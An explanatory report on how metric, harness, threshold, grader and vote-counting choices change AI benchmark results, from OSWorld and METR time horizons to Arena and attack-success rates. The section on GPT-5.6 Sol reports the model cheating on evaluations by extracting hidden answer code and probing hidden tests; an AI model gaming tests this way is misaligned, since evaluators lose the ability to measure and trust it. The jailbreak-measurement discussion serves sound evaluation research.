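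Researchers also dispute the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The statistic divides the total rise, 85 points, by the median step, 10 points. The result, 8.5, is below the cut-off for emergence, even though most readers would call the last step a jump. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, and that researchers still can't say in general which jumps reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

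Larger GPT-3 models are better at addition whichever metric is used, but the choice of metric can change the conclusion about whether they improved suddenly. Exact match can still be the right metric. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, so the jump in exact match may be what matters to it, even if the errors fell smoothly.

### Finished tasks and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, reports both binary and partial accuracy for the same models. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that binary accuracy counts only tasks with a perfect final score, while partial accuracy averages the scores on all tasks. The OSWorld 2.0 benchmark has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts scattered across an email account and a bank's website. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. Tasks have 27 checkpoints on average, which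 the grader compares with the final state of the computer.

The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% on the binary metric and 54.8% on the partial one. Checkpoint passes cluster, so an agent completes some tasks and makes no progress on others. If passes were independent, an agent with a 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would finish roughly one task in 11 million.

This clustering affects the ranking of the next two systems, which reverses with the choice of metric. Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the binary metric, 18.2% to 13.0%, but slightly lower on the partial metric, 48.9% to 49.5%. In a separate analysis with one run per model, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 31%. GPT-5.5 apparently makes partial progress more often, while Opus 4.7 finishes more often. Neither lead is secure. XLANG Lab calls the partial scores essentially a tie.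 If the two binary scores came from independent samples of 108 tasks, the standard error of their difference would be about 4.9 points, nearly as large as the 5.2-point gap.

The choice of score also affects claims about run conditions. When the researchers let Opus 4.7 send several commands at once, its binary score rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, while its partial score stayed at about 49%. Depending on the score used, a team could report from the same runs that batching commands helps this model or that it has no effect. For Opus 4.8, both scores rose.

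XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because a binary metric gives the same zero to an agent that does nothing and one that misses a final verification step. It still treats the binary score as primary, which seems right for a claim that an agent can take over work completely. An employee who wants to be reimbursed may get very little from an agent that completes half the checkpoints for filing an expense report. Partial credit is more useful for measuring progress, but people have to decide what the checkpoints are and how much each is worth.

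*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for its current flagship model, reports scores on OSWorld 2.0 of 72.6% for Astra and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These are partial scores on a subset of the tasks that works without internet access, and OpenAI gives no binary scores. Comparing Astra's 72.6% with the 20.6% for Opus 4.8 would therefore mix different models, metrics and sets of tasks. Even the 2.4-point lead over Opus 5 is weak evidence of which model finishes more tasks, because smaller leads in partial score reversed under the binary metric in XLANG Lab's results.

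### How METR computes a time horizon

A threshold can also enter after scoring, when a team summarises a range of results in one number. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, does this with its time horizon, the task length, measured by how long humans take, at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans two hours, though the model might finish them in minutes. In January 2026, METR tried to correct the misreading that such a model can work alone for two hours.

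The suite has about 230 tasks, from one-second questions to jobs of more than 20 hours. METR times people on the tasks where it can and otherwise has a researcher estimate the length. Models typically attempt each task eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

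Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. If t equals h, the formula gives one half. METR finds the h and β that best fit each model's results, and gives less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

The 50% threshold is a choice, and METR also reports an 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in March 2026 was 11 hours 59 minutes, while its 80% horizon, from the same curve, was about 1 hour 10 minutes. Someone deciding whether to hand over work that nobody will check should probably give more weight to the 80% horizon, and might want an even higher threshold.

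Changing the threshold can also change which model is ahead. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, and another has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1. The first leads at 50%, but its 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, while the second's is two. This reversal is possible only because METR fits a separate β for each model. With a shared β, every model's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon. In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, the version with a shared β best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, so some reversals between thresholds may come from noise in the estimates of β.

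The same note describes a mistake in the original calculation, a penalty term that made the curves too shallow. Correcting it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

In one METR experiment, a strictly better set of results produced a lower headline score. METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so even a few make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly at long task lengths, where there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it, so it crosses 50% later. Removing the short-task failures made the curve steeper, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled.

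The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which a model might have seen in training, cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can influence the estimate. It is also uncertain how long people take on long tasks. METR notes that 31 tasks in the January 2026 version of the suite took eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of them.

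These choices mostly affect the size of METR's claims. METR found that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, a much larger change than any of these choices makes. A claim that one recent model's horizon is a few hours longer than another's is much less secure.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR faced a choice that mattered far more than the shape of the curve. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

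Under its standard rule, METR counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, about 24 times the standard figure. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to measure legitimate work that the model can replace. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating, so this rule may understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

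Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. The treatment of cheating therefore changes Sol's score and can reverse its ranking against Mythos. That treatment depends on an earlier judgment about which attempts were cheating. METR also suspects that the wording of the prompts and tasks influences how often a model cheats.

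METR still had to decide whether Sol was dangerous. It concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities that the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon did little to support it. In METR's later update from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

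### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, scores models by how efficiently they use actions compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private games: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

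The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains from one request to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, with all the information needed to solve the games. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with its developer's own memory features.

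Before Astra came out, OpenAI had argued for its own settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the official harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models to work with these features and uses them in its products, so a customer would be more interested in the higher score.

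An identical interface may not disadvantage every model equally, since one model may depend more on retained reasoning than another. ARC Prize's position is still reasonable for comparing models, because otherwise the scores would also reflect each company's skill at building harnesses. ARC Prize also thinks that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the minimal interface, which is a judgment about what the test should measure.

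The harness also changes how much other settings matter. Across six levels of reasoning effort, Astra's Standard score varied from 17.5% to 62.7%, while its Provider Adapter score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%. OpenAI reports the highest score across effort levels. Compared with choosing a single setting in advance, this makes little difference with the Provider Adapter but could add up to 45 points with the Standard harness.

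OpenAI's launch table listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, with a footnote about Astra's different harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Mixing harnesses inflates Astra's lead over Sol from about 55 points to 92, though Astra is well ahead either way. However, the claim that Astra has essentially solved the benchmark doesn't hold with the Standard harness. Astra's lead over Opus 5 may also depend on the harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 cleared every level in a harness built by Nvidia, though not necessarily efficiently.

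Published scores can also change after a launch. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived versions of OpenAI's announcement and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These changes moved it from ahead of Sol, which had 83.0%, to behind it and then level with it. Astra's 97.6% was the top score throughout. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run.

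## Win rates and graded scores: counting judgments

A team can report a win rate for a chess program or a chatbot, and in both cases a fixed rule turns the wins into a score. The rules of chess determine whether a program has checkmated its opponent, but a chatbot wins when a person or a judge model compares two answers to the same question and prefers the chatbot's. The final chatbot ranking is therefore a count of judgments.

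### From votes to a ranking

The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 and now goes by the name Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. A plain average of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that gives each competitor i a strength b_i and assumes that

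P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j))).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A model's chance of winning a vote depends only on the difference between the two models' strengths, so equally strong models each have a 50% chance. Leaderboards usually rescale the strengths so that a gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of votes (*RSI Arena*, 2026).

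The formula assumes that one number, b_i, is enough to describe a model. If some voters want working code and others want good poetry, b_i is an average over the two groups, and its value depends on how many of each visited the site.

Researchers also have to decide how to count ties. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people compare browser games built by AI systems, counts a tie or a vote that both games are bad as half a win for each side. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, dropped ties from their study of Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Suppose two models each face the same opponent 100 times. Model A wins 30, loses 15 and ties 55, while model B wins 60, loses 35 and ties 5. Model A has the higher win rate if ties are dropped (67% to 63%), but model B does if ties count as half-wins (62.5% to 57.5%).

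### Style as a bias or a merit

People tend to vote for longer and more heavily formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, dealt with this by adding a term to the formula:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b_i − b_j + γz))).

Here z is the measured difference in style between the two answers, and γ is the weight of that difference, estimated from all the votes. Arena's first version had four such terms, for length, headers, bold text and lists.

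Suppose model i wins 60% of its votes against model j. The formula gives a difference in strength of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If i's longer and better-formatted answers account for 0.50 on the same scale, the remaining difference is about −0.09, which gives an adjusted win rate of 48% from the same votes. The 48% predicts how often i would win if both answers had the same style. If i nearly always writes longer answers than j, few of their votes compare answers in the same style, so the prediction depends heavily on votes between other models.

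On Arena, the adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B. Length had the largest effect. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*.

Whether this makes the ranking fairer depends on why people voted. Someone asking how to reset a router is better served by six numbered steps than by a dense paragraph, so a vote for the list can reflect its usefulness. Another visitor may vote for an answer because it has bold headings, without checking either answer. Both votes contribute to the same γ. Li and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, since setting out the reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better. Arena later extended the adjustment to an answer's sentiment, and warned that a positive tone may also correlate with quality.

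The Compar:IA study shows how much a ranking can depend on which features it adjusts for. Zilinskas and colleagues, one of whom works for Compar:IA, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models. When they adjusted for formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure together, 36 models moved by at least ten ranks. Variety of vocabulary had one of the strongest associations with winning, with 16.8% higher odds for each increase of one standard deviation. Adjusting for it means treating it as a distraction, though many editors would call a varied vocabulary part of good writing.

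On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. People's expectations about model rankings come from other evaluations, so they can't independently support the adjusted order, even though many people who follow AI would find it more believable. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared their own rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. For the 38 models that also appear in Epoch AI's capabilities index, the rank correlation with that index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The uncertainty was too large to tell whether the raw or the formatting-adjusted ranking agreed better with any benchmark they tested.

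They suggest an experiment that varies the presentation while holding the content fixed. This would measure how far presentation sways voters, but not whether they are wrong to care about presentation, because that depends on what a good answer is. They also recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, which at least lets readers choose between them.

### What more votes can and can't correct

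Counting many votes can protect a result from individual errors in a way that relying on one referee's opinion of a paper cannot. A voter may be tired, careless or ignorant of the subject, but if voters' errors are independent and don't favour either model, they largely cancel out. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of a win rate is about 5 percentage points with 100 votes and half a point with 10,000.

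Collecting more votes doesn't remove a bias that the voters share. Suppose two models give equally good answers, but the wordier one wins 55% of the time because some visitors prefer longer answers. This looks like noise after 100 votes, but after 10,000 it is ten standard errors from an even split, and the leaderboard will rank the wordier model higher with high statistical confidence. That confidence is justified only as a claim about what these visitors prefer. The votes may also be less independent than they look. Compar:IA's data has no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues couldn't check whether a few people had cast many of the votes.

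A large number of votes doesn't guarantee a secure top ranking either. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model, largely because the first two models were nearly tied. With the second-place model excluded from the data, changing the leader took 38 removals. These are worst cases, where an analyst seeks out the most damaging votes to remove. They don't mean that two careless visitors would normally decide the ranking, but they are a reason to give little weight to a narrow lead.

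### Private testing on Arena

A leaderboard can also mislead if a company chooses which of its models to publish after seeing the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could publish the score of the variant they preferred without disclosing the rest. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena.

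Every score is an estimate affected by chance, and the highest of several estimates is probably too high. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But a company that publishes the better of two scores still gains from noise. When each score has a standard error of about 11 points, the better of two identical copies will score 6 points too high on average.

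The two sides differ more on how large the gain becomes with many variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new visitors vote on the released model. With an 11-point advantage, a model wins 51.6% of the time against an otherwise equal opponent. This effect is small, but it could easily move a model up a place or two on a leaderboard with four models within 17 points.

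Arena's argument about fresh votes applies only to advantages that come from luck. If the variants really differ, as the two versions of the larger model probably did, new votes won't remove the winner's advantage. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, which is fair if "best" means the one Arena's visitors like most. But if the variants differ mainly in length and formatting, a company that tests 27 of them is selecting for style, and the dispute is again about whether style is a merit.

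Arena also said that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that it would explain this more clearly. If more than ten models had been in testing at once, it planned to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response had not addressed the selective reporting. The provisional label deals with lucky scores from testing, but readers still can't see how the unpublished variants scored.

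Selective publication can also affect leaderboards that don't rely on votes. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how many hidden variants a company could have tested before luck might explain its published lead. The number is higher when the variants are similar, because near-copies give the company fewer separate chances to be lucky. In their examples, 27 related variants required the same safety margin as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. They also audited 394 claims that one model outranked the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which uses fixed benchmarks, and found that 391 lacked statistical support even before allowing for hidden variants.

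### How closely judge models agree with experts

Asking people to compare answers is slow and expensive, so many teams use a judge model instead. The usual argument is that judge models agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises an early study that found over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat.

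Later studies often report kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *PRBench* (2025), two experts and several judge models marked whether answers to 101 professional tasks met each item of a rubric. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.589, and the best judge model's average kappa with the experts was 0.605. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judge models and put 27 of them in its human-level tier.

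These results support using judge models to mark answers against a rubric. But someone has to decide what a good answer contains before marking starts, and two markers can agree perfectly while using a poor rubric. Open-ended comparisons are harder for people as well. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared research reports written by AI systems. The judge model agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The sample was only ten pairs of reports, but a judge model can plausibly be closer to the typical expert than another expert is.

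In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties. The answers came from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

The judge models generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but they ordered the others differently. Feng and colleagues measured agreement between the judges' and physicians' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Averaged over five aspects of quality, tau was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers, which the physicians had placed last on all five aspects. Combining the three judges did not solve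 the problem, as tau was still only −0.07.

Some of this disagreement is less serious than it looks. With four systems there are only six pairs to order, so swapping two neighbours lowers tau by a third. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so a judge model that reversed those two would have had a much lower tau because of a very small difference. This doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 rated its own answers so highly.

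The physicians' votes also need careful interpretation, because OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the survey. Its lead on accuracy fell from 25 points to 14 on questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark. Answer length also mattered. Every system won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. The physicians may have marked it down for omitting things that a doctor needs, or they may have mistaken brevity for inaccuracy. Having specialists vote did not remove this problem, which also affects Arena.

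### What happens when the judge or the rubric changes

Changing the judge often alters the scores more than the ranking. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) replaced GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge of three models on 50 tasks. On one measure the top model's score fell from 78.4% to 67.9%, but the order of the three stayed the same on all six measures. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), four judge models ranked answers to legal tasks almost identically. These judges were all models, though, and could share a preference for certain kinds of answer, as Arena's visitors can.

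Studies that compare more models find more changes in rank. *Before the Action* (2026) compared a judge model's ranking of 16 models with one based on 1,500 expert judgments. The top three matched exactly in finance and biomedicine, but one model lower in the biomedical ranking moved nine places. *OSCAR* (2026) corrected judge models' verdicts for answer order, answer length, and whether an answer came from the judge's own model family, and the corrections changed which model topped a leaderboard. Such changes aren't always due to favouritism. When *AlienBench* (2026) removed the judge that came from the same company as the model under test, three of four models kept their rank and the fourth rose.

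A judge may not closely follow the rubric that sets out its standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 health conversations and their answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the rubric, so a judge following it should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A small language model wrote the reversed rubrics, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that could hardly explain so large a shortfall. A team that publishes its rubric therefore still needs to show that the judge applied the intended standard.

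### The rate of compliance with harmful requests

Safety researchers face the same problem with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with when testers try to get past its safeguards. Each success depends on a judgment that the model's answer was harmful. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another or that a new safeguard works.

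Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make a comparison of two rates sound. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Their examples show how the choice of requests, the number of attempts and the grader can each violate one of these conditions.

One published set of 160 requests labeled "harmful" included a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the set's ten requests about political activities. They judged seven others borderline and two clearly harmless. A model that answers the harmless requests gets a worse safety score, even though most people would want it to answer them.

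The number of attempts matters because many studies count a request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1% and K is 392, that probability is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues took the figure of 392 from a real study, which reported 89% for its own method, using the best of 392 responses to each request, and 31% for a rival, using a single response.

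The number of attempts can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A complies with any request 10% of the time, while model B always complies with 15% of requests and never with the others. With one attempt per request, A looks safer because its compliance rate is 10% and B's is 15%. With ten attempts, A complies at least once on 65% of requests, while B's rate is still 15%. The one-attempt rate is more relevant to a user who asks once, and the ten-attempt rate to someone who keeps trying.

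The grader may also make different errors on different models. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two models, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's answers. The grader could still catch 76% of real successes and wrongly count 16% of failures as successes for the first model, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The measured success rates would then be 46% and 60%, making the second model look much less safe than the first, although they are equally safe. To justify a comparison, researchers therefore need the grader's error rates for each model as well as its overall accuracy.

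Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested how much the grader matters in practice. They reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then applied eight graders from this literature to the same answers by two older Llama models. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. For four of the graders, their counts imply the following overall rates:

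| Grader | Labelled successes missed | Other answers counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's total is close to the human total, but the researcher had labelled 45 of its 58 successes as failures. Many were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Other disagreements were about what counts as harmful. For example, a model asked for fake news might write an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla and add that it is false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a success because the model didn't refuse, but a person may well judge it harmless.

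Converting graded scores into a success rate also requires choosing a threshold. One judge model scored answers from 1 to 5. From the same grades, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, and 1.3% when they counted only 5s. A study that doesn't report its threshold therefore omits a choice that can change the result more than threefold.

The choice of grader could also change which model looked safer. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 a higher rate than Llama-3, 4.4% to 1.9%, although this gap wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI Moderation gave Llama-3 the higher rate, 7.7% to 3.5%. The human labels showed little difference between the models, but one person assigned them all, and Wan and colleagues don't treat them as ground truth.

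The comparison of two attack methods depended much less on the choice of grader. One method succeeded far more often than the other under all eight graders, but on Llama-3 the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. The choice of grader therefore affected the size of the difference but not which method came out ahead.

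## Whether the outcome measures the intended property

Researchers can get every test, metric and run condition right and still misread the score. This can happen even with a careful benchmark such as GPQA, which has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The questions are so hard that experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined what a high score could support. They judged that it mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences. They thought more evidence was needed to claim that the model can answer graduate-level questions in specialised sciences generally, and that a high score gives very little support to the claim that it has general reasoning ability.

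All three claims could rest on the same correctly computed GPQA score, so rerunning the benchmark or checking its answer key wouldn't show which to believe. That depends on construct validity, which is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended property.

### How psychologists approached the problem

An employer who gives applicants a test with wooden blocks wants to know who will do the job well. He can find out whether the test predicts this by comparing people's scores with their later work. A psychologist testing for anxiety has no such outcome to compare scores with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, worked out what the psychologist could do instead.

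In one of their examples, a test called X correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. Using X to predict sweating requires no interpretation. But if a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. If further evidence shows that X also correlates with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, but hardly at all with the student's career aims, anxiety looks like a much better interpretation than ambition.

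A construct's nomological network, as Cronbach and Meehl called it, is the system of laws that connects it to other constructs and to observations. People have to agree on most of this network before evidence can persuade all of them. If one psychologist counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open assault, the same findings can convince one that a test of aggressiveness works and the other that it doesn't. AI researchers would have the same problem with an honesty benchmark if they disagreed about whether an honest model must volunteer unwelcome facts.

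Cronbach and Meehl's example of the thermometer suggests that human judgment need not always have the last word on whether a test works. People first had an idea of temperature because some things felt hotter than others, and they took a column of mercury seriously only because it roughly agreed with touch. But the mercury proved more consistent than touch and gave nearly the same melting point for different samples of a material, and physicists eventually explained why it worked. Now, if a hand and a thermometer disagree, people trust the thermometer. An AI benchmark could in principle gain the same authority over human reviewers, but agreeing with them would only be the first step.

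Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a 1995 restatement of his 1989 chapter, that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and not to the test itself. He called it an "overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on the score. He named two ways a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out an important part of the intended property. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than that property affects the score, as when long questions in a physics exam penalise slow readers, or a familiar passage in a reading test lets some pupils answer from memory. A coding benchmark has the same fault as the familiar passage if the model saw its solutions in training.

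What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but is part of the broader "mathematical power" that US mathematics teachers wanted to assess. Similarly, the open-source maintainers who rejected working patches for poor style raised the question of whether style is part of bug fixing.

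Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned validation into an argument with two stages. A tester first states the claims that a particular reading of the score involves, and then evaluates them. Kane discussed four kinds of inference that typically lie between a performance and a decision. The invented team that tested method A on SWE-bench Verified would need all of them:

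| Inference | What the team has to accept | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A patch that passes the tests fixes the bug | Tests that check too little |
| Generalization | These 500 bugs stand for others of the same kind | An unusual sample of bugs |
| Extrapolation | Success on such bugs predicts success in everyday software work | Work that depends on talking to users |
| Decision | The gain justifies adopting method A | Costs or risks that the score leaves out |

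Evidence that supports one inference may not support the next. Adding 5,000 more bugs from the same Python projects would strengthen the generalization but wouldn't show anything about everyday work. The audits of SWE-bench were mostly about scoring, so even if the tests were repaired perfectly, most of the argument would still need to be made.

Kane and Messick both include the use of a score in its validity. Cizek objects in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what a score means and the support for what people do with it. The distinction is useful for AI because a hospital could agree that GPQA measures knowledge of chemistry and still have no reason to let a high-scoring model advise patients.

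### Four kinds of evidence for one benchmark

Psychologists divide the evidence for validity into several kinds, four of which come up repeatedly in work on AI. Each would bear differently on the claim that GPQA measures scientific reasoning.

Content validity is how fully a test's questions cover the construct. Cronbach and Meehl describe establishing it by defining a universe of possible items and sampling from it systematically. GPQA omits medicine and engineering, and no multiple-choice test requires a model to design an experiment, which most scientists would call a central part of scientific reasoning. These gaps are not a problem if the claim is only about multiple-choice questions in three sciences.

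Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Models that do well on GPQA should also do well on, for example, long physics problems with no answer options. If a model's performance fell sharply without the options, that would suggest it had partly relied on eliminating implausible answers.

Discriminant validity requires a test's scores to correlate less with measures of other properties than with measures of the intended one. If GPQA scores correlated as strongly with scores on a quiz about historical dates as with scores on other science tests, GPQA might be measuring recall, or some general quality that helps with every test. Strong correlation with other science tests wouldn't rule this out, because those tests might have the same flaw.

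Criterion validity is agreement with an outside standard that people already accept. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest comparing GPQA with real exams from graduate programmes. But somebody has to choose the standard, and it may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who validates a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings, then learns that the psychiatrist rated an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. A professor's opinion of a student's reasoning might sometimes rest on similarly weak evidence.

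### A review of 445 benchmarks

Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, asked how AI research compares.

The researchers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models left 2,189. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini's relevance decisions on 50 papers that people had labelled, then used the model to narrow the set to 522. 29 experts read these papers, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

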